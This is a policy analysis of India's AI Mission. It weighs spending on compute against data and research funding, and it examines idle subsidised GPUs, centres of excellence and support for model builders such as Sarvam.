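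At a Carnegie India summit on 3 December 2026, Amitabh Nag, who runs Bhashini, described how it gathers data. For languages with no digital data, fieldwork began with people describing pictures aloud and then translating their descriptions. Bhashini now appeals for voluntary contributions, and state governments run their own campaigns, some of them paid. Goa, for example, is collecting Konkani data (Prokerala, *Data key to take language AI to every citizen*, 2026).

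Suri favours digitising old broadcasts and newspapers, which he considers more scalable than fieldwork or synthetic data. This is sensible for languages with a press and a radio service, but it does little for languages that people speak but rarely write, which are the main concern of Nishant Sahdev, a physicist at the University of North Carolina.

Sahdev (2026), in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that the Mission should direct its next spending to data. Computing gets cheaper every year without India's help, and a GPU bought now will be scrap within about eight years. Human language data, however, is getting scarcer. Machine-written text is filling the web and making rare words and regional usage rarer, privacy law is making collection more expensive, and some languages will disappear when their last elderly speakers die. He proposes paying people to record their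 languages and digitising court records, university theses and All India Radio's tapes. He also values Bhashini's traffic as a record of how Indians speak, though keeping it for training would raise the same problem as the payment records, because people submitted their sentences to get a translation.

This argument is urgent only for the small languages. Marathi and Bhojpuri each have tens of millions of speakers and will still have them in ten years, so India could delay recording them about as safely as it could delay buying GPUs. Yet Indian AI companies can find most of their customers among speakers of these large languages. Cheaper chips in 2030 also won't help a researcher who needs to train a model now. PIB defends the government's subsidy on those grounds, saying that the lack of computing power had restricted AI development to a few large institutions. Nag adds that people keep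 contributing data when they can see a service working in their own language, and such a service needs computing power to run.

These replies weaken the case against spending on compute more than the case for recording. Sahdev accepts that researchers need machines, and he would have to move little money. Moving five per cent of the Mission's compute budget, about Rs 228 crore, would more than double its planned spending on datasets.

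## Research funding, institutions and compute

The third gap Suri identifies is in research. He writes that India spends about 0.6% of its GDP on all research and development, while countries that compete on innovation typically spend 3 to 4%. Companies pay for only 36.4% of India's total, compared with roughly 70% in the United States, and those in India spend almost nothing on AI research. He adds that India has few well-funded research institutions, its patents and citations lag behind its output of papers, its researchers lack computing power, and its centres of excellence (publicly funded centres devoted to one field or use of AI) have too little money.

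### The Rs 990 crore sum

The government allocated Rs 990 crore over five years to the three centres. Each gets Rs 66 crore, or about $7 million, a year, which is very little for frontier work. The lowest bids to rent out Nvidia's H100, a chip suited to training large models, were around Rs 140 an hour, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). At that price, before any subsidy, a centre's whole annual budget would rent about 540 H100s for the year.

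Suri probably attributes the Rs 990 crore for these centres to the wrong body. He sets it beside the Mission's spending on infrastructure and start-ups, as if it were the Mission's research budget. But the Mission's seven pillars and overheads already add up to its full outlay, and none of them is for these centres. The money more likely belongs to the Ministry of Education, which announced them. Suri also leaves out the Mission's Innovation Centre, which was to get almost exactly twice as much. This weakens his criticism of the Mission, though each centre still has only $7 million a year.

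The government has since approved many more centres, bringing the total to 58 across the states and territories by August 2026, with work begun on 22, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Suri wanted four to six large ones. Having 58 will spread researchers and equipment even more thinly, unless most of the centres exist to apply AI locally.

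### Papers, patents and citations

India ranked fourth in the world for AI papers published from 2010 to 2019, eighth for AI patents from 2002 to 2019 and fifteenth for citations. Suri treats patents as a measure of quality and concludes that the quality of Indian research lags behind its quantity.

Patents are a poor measure of research quality. Whether researchers apply for one depends on the law, the cost and whether they expect to sell anything, and Suri himself mentions high costs, weak protection and slow lawsuits. DeepSeek, his example of success, gave its R1 model away. The patent ranking also starts eight years before the ranking of research papers, while India's share of papers grew mostly in later years. Because patents usually follow research by several years, a country whose research was growing quickly would rank lower on patents than on papers even if the research was good.

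The citation ranking is better evidence for Suri's argument, but it partly reflects researchers' international connections. Only 16% of India's AI papers from 2010 to 2019 had a co-author from another country, the lowest share among the ten largest producers, and papers with foreign co-authors generally have more impact. Suri also cites a Stanford ranking of institutions in which nine of the top ten are Chinese, but it ranks them by number of papers, the measure he thinks overstates India's strength.

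In the text, Suri gives no national ranking later than 2019. One chart tracks papers through 2024 and shows India gaining on the United States but not on China. Another shows India doing badly on patents granted. Carnegie India corrected both charts after publication because the first used slightly old data and the second displayed an unrelated figure. The Indian government now prefers Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy ranking of November 2025, which puts India third, as ANI reported. That ranking covers a country's AI activity as a whole, so India can rank third on it and much lower on citations.

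### Seven recommendations and two research funds

Suri first wants the government to push Indian IT services firms and conglomerates, which can afford it, to invest in AI research. The government has since set up a fund with a similar aim, the Research, Development and Innovation scheme, which has Rs 1 lakh crore (Rs 1 trillion) over six years for AI, quantum computing, biotechnology, energy and other fields. The Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* explains that the scheme lends cheaply to fund managers, who lend to companies at low or zero interest or buy shares in start-ups. The scheme supports technologies at an advanced stage of development, so it will do little for basic research.

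The fund is large compared with the Mission, but it would close little of the gap that Suri describes. India's GDP is roughly Rs 350 lakh crore, so spending the whole fund evenly would raise research spending by about 0.05% of GDP a year. The fund has also started slowly. The government budgeted Rs 20,000 crore for 2025-26, cut that to Rs 3,000 crore during the year, and budgeted Rs 20,000 crore again for 2026-27.

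Universities depend more on grants from the Anusandhan National Research Foundation (ANRF), the national funding body. Suri wants it to have a substantial AI programme. Only Rs 14,000 crore of its planned Rs 50,000 crore over five years is to come from the central government, with the rest coming from companies, philanthropists and other donors. That is optimistic, because on Suri's own figures industry pays for only about a third of India's research. The government's yearly budget for the foundation has stayed at about Rs 2,000 crore, below the Rs 2,800 crore a year needed to spread its Rs 14,000 crore evenly over five years.

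Suri's other recommendations are mostly about institutions. He wants 15 to 20 partnerships between companies and research institutions, like the laboratory Nokia opened with the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru. He also wants research parks to have autonomy, strong intellectual property rules and freedom to raise their own money. The co-authorship figure supports his call for exchange programmes and joint research with other countries.

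Suri also wants India to concentrate on a few fields where it has an advantage or a particular need, such as drug design, cancer screening and crop management. This is sensible for a country with little to spend. But most of these fields apply AI to another science, so India could do well in all of them without leading in AI research.

The sixth recommendation concerns multinationals, which have more than 1,700 centres in India employing 1.9 million people. Their engineering research and development brought in $36 billion in the 2024 financial year, which is more than India's entire research spending if the 0.6% figure is right. However, that revenue includes a lot of product development. Suri wants multinationals to build more laboratories with Indian universities. He also wants the government to encourage their best AI engineers to leave and found start-ups, but he doesn't consider that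 this may make the multinationals less willing to build the laboratories.

### What the Mission has spent

When Suri wrote, the Mission had spent almost nothing, so his complaint that it favoured compute is more about its plans and attention than its spending. The table combines the first budget, which Agrawal reported, with later figures from the Takshashila Institution.

| Financial year | First budget (Rs crore) | Revised (Rs crore) | Spent (Rs crore) |
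|---|---|---|---|
| 2024-25 | 551.75 | | 19.24 |
| 2025-26 | 2,000 | 800 | |
| 2026-27 | 1,000 | | |

The Mission spent under 0.2% of its outlay in its first year. By 9 February 2026, IndiaAI, the body that runs the programme, had received a total of Rs 400.94 crore, or 3.9% of the outlay, according to the personal website veda.ng, which cites a parliamentary reply. If the Mission spends everything in the latest budgets, it will have used about Rs 1,820 crore after three of its five years, and would have to spend over Rs 4,200 crore in each of the last two to use the rest.

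Takshashila describes more than Rs 1,100 crore of computing subsidy as disbursed by early 2026. That is nearly three times what IndiaAI had received, so most of it must have been promised but not yet paid.

In February 2026, Vaishnaw outlined a Mission 2.0 with more emphasis on research, small businesses and the spread of AI, according to Telecomlive's *Union Minster Ashwini Vaishnaw outlines IndiaAI Mission 2.0* (2026). Suri had asked for more emphasis on research a year earlier. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that the Cabinet had approved Mission 2.0. In July, the Cabinet approved Semicon 2.0, a semiconductor programme with an outlay of Rs 1.27 lakh crore, about twelve times that of the AI Mission, according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026).

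### Are there too few GPUs or too few users?

When Suri's paper came out, limited access to GPUs looked like the main obstacle for Indian start-ups and researchers, Thomas reported in *India's AI ambitions face GPU supply and cost challenges*. Suri repeats a ministerial announcement that the government had "already procured" 10,000 GPUs and would raise the number to over 18,000. But private cloud companies own the chips, and the government agrees prices with them and pays part of the users' bills. Much of the new national capacity already existed and was made available at a lower price. Of the 18,693 GPUs that bidders had offered by February 2025, 14,461 were already running on their premises, according to a government reply to the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house.

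The supply has since grown well past the Mission's target of 10,000 GPUs, to 38,231 by March 2026, according to *IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs, Approves 190 Projects to Boost Ecosystem* (2026). Most of these chips were idle. The best figures come from a letter IndiaAI sent to providers, which *The Economic Times* reported and veda.ng summarises. Providers had committed 33,099 GPUs, IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 to users, and users were running 7,418, or 22% of those committed. The Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* counts 15,114 "in use" but gives no source, and that figure is closer to the number assigned than to the number running.

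According to the letter's figures, about 80% of the 25,681 idle GPUs had no assigned user, and the other 20% had users who weren't running them. Most of the problem therefore arises before GPUs are assigned, but the figures don't show whether the cause is a lack of applicants or slow approval. In *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026), Telecomlive blames slow deployment, slow allocation and users' lack of money.

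Takshashila's analysts blame the access rules. A start-up needs official recognition and experience in AI, and a researcher needs an h-index of at least 5, meaning five papers with at least five citations each. Requests for under 5,000 GPU hours, enough to run eight chips for 26 days, get automatic approval once a month, while larger ones go to a committee. The analysts would rather give vouchers to users who agree to publish the resulting models and data. Users could spend the vouchers with any cloud company that meets open standards.

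Vouchers would shorten the wait, but users would still have to pay. Even after the 40% subsidy that most users get, eight H100s for a month at Rs 140 an hour each would cost about Rs 4.8 lakh, more than twice the Mission's postgraduate fellowship. A consultant told Singh (2026, *India's AI compute race*) that a seven-day limit on leases puts longer training runs at risk. Omprakash Subbarao, head of the research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, said that many of the GPUs are better suited to running models than training them, and that the Mission had not yet made the service reliable enough for researchers to plan around. A researcher can therefore be short of usable computing while most of the country's subsidised chips are idle.

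Officials have begun to treat demand as the problem. A senior official told Business Standard in October 2026 that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", and the government is likely to let providers sell capacity abroad at commercial rates. Yet it is also adding 10,000 GPUs and, unlike before, will buy five years of computing time on them in advance and allocate it to users as they apply. At the earlier average bid of Rs 115 an hour, that would cost about Rs 5,000 crore, more than the Mission's whole compute budget. Bids for five years may well be lower, but the government would still pay for the chips even if nobody used them, and Sahdev's warning about ageing hardware would apply to public money.

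The case for more chips depends on future demand. Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty (2026), of the Strategic Foresight Group in Mumbai, want India to at least double its 38,000 GPUs by 2028. They compare that number with 110,000 in China and 850,000 in the United States, counting H100-level chips. They also propose a national programme to use AI for scientific discovery, with 10 to 12 research centres. Priyadarshini (2026), in *MeitY’s Abhishek Singh*, reports a senior MeitY official as saying that India could need 200,000 GPUs as millions of people take up AI. Both estimates may be right about 2030, but neither is a reason to add chips now, when existing ones have no users.

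A government comparison unintentionally makes Suri's emphasis on talent and research look more plausible. In March 2025 the Press Information Bureau wrote that the planned facility of 18,693 GPUs had nearly nine times DeepSeek's capacity, which implies about 2,100 GPUs for DeepSeek. The comparison is loose, since the Indian chips belong to several companies with many customers. But Sarvam alone reportedly got 4,096 H100s for six months. If DeepSeek could build its model with about half as many chips, a lack of hardware is a poor explanation for the absence of an Indian equivalent.

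### Sarvam and the choice of champions

The Mission has put much of its effort into Indian models. ANI reported that by August 2026 the Mission had chosen 20 proposals, 12 for large multimodal models and 8 for small language models, and that the developers keep the intellectual property. Sarvam has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and other teams have released speech, multilingual and video models. The latest model family, Chariot-1, came out in November 2026, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

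The developers of such models still get most of the computing subsidy. ThePrint counted 304 approvals up to 8 October, with model builders getting 83% of the Rs 1,275 crore committed. Researchers, students and fellows got 0.8%, some of them just Rs 18. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan use this count to argue that India is backing a few selected companies without creating the conditions for an industry. They want many firms to be able to experiment and fail in chips, data, applications and security as well as models, and they distrust committees that ration computing.

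Model builders would get most of the money under almost any fair system, because training one large model costs far more than a student's project. Hari Balaji, a consultant at EY India, told Singh that India should concentrate its GPUs on a few deserving users because scale matters so much at the frontier. That would justify turning researchers away if chips were scarce, but most are idle, so the Mission could double researchers' subsidy for about Rs 10 crore without taking any GPUs from Sarvam.

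Sarvam drew criticism in November 2026 when it announced a service for running open models, including Chinese ones. Critics asked why a company with public support for building Indian models was building a business on foreign ones. The government denied any misuse, and Sarvam said its commercial platform runs on GPUs bought with private money, according to Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026). If that is right, the company has not diverted the subsidy. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan accept that Sarvam must be held accountable for the models it promised, but they are more interested in the policies that made this business attractive.

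The government may also share in Sarvam's profits. It is to take a stake of 1 to 2% through instruments linked to the computing subsidy, in a funding round that values the company at $1.5 billion, according to the Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. At that valuation the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million, compared with a reported subsidy of Rs 98.68 crore, or about $11 million. The public could therefore profit from the deal, but the government would also have a financial interest in one of the companies it chooses between.

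The Indian government is considering asking critical sectors such as defence and aerospace to prefer Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). This would give Indian developers steady buyers and reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, but buyers would have to use weaker models wherever the Indian ones had not caught up.
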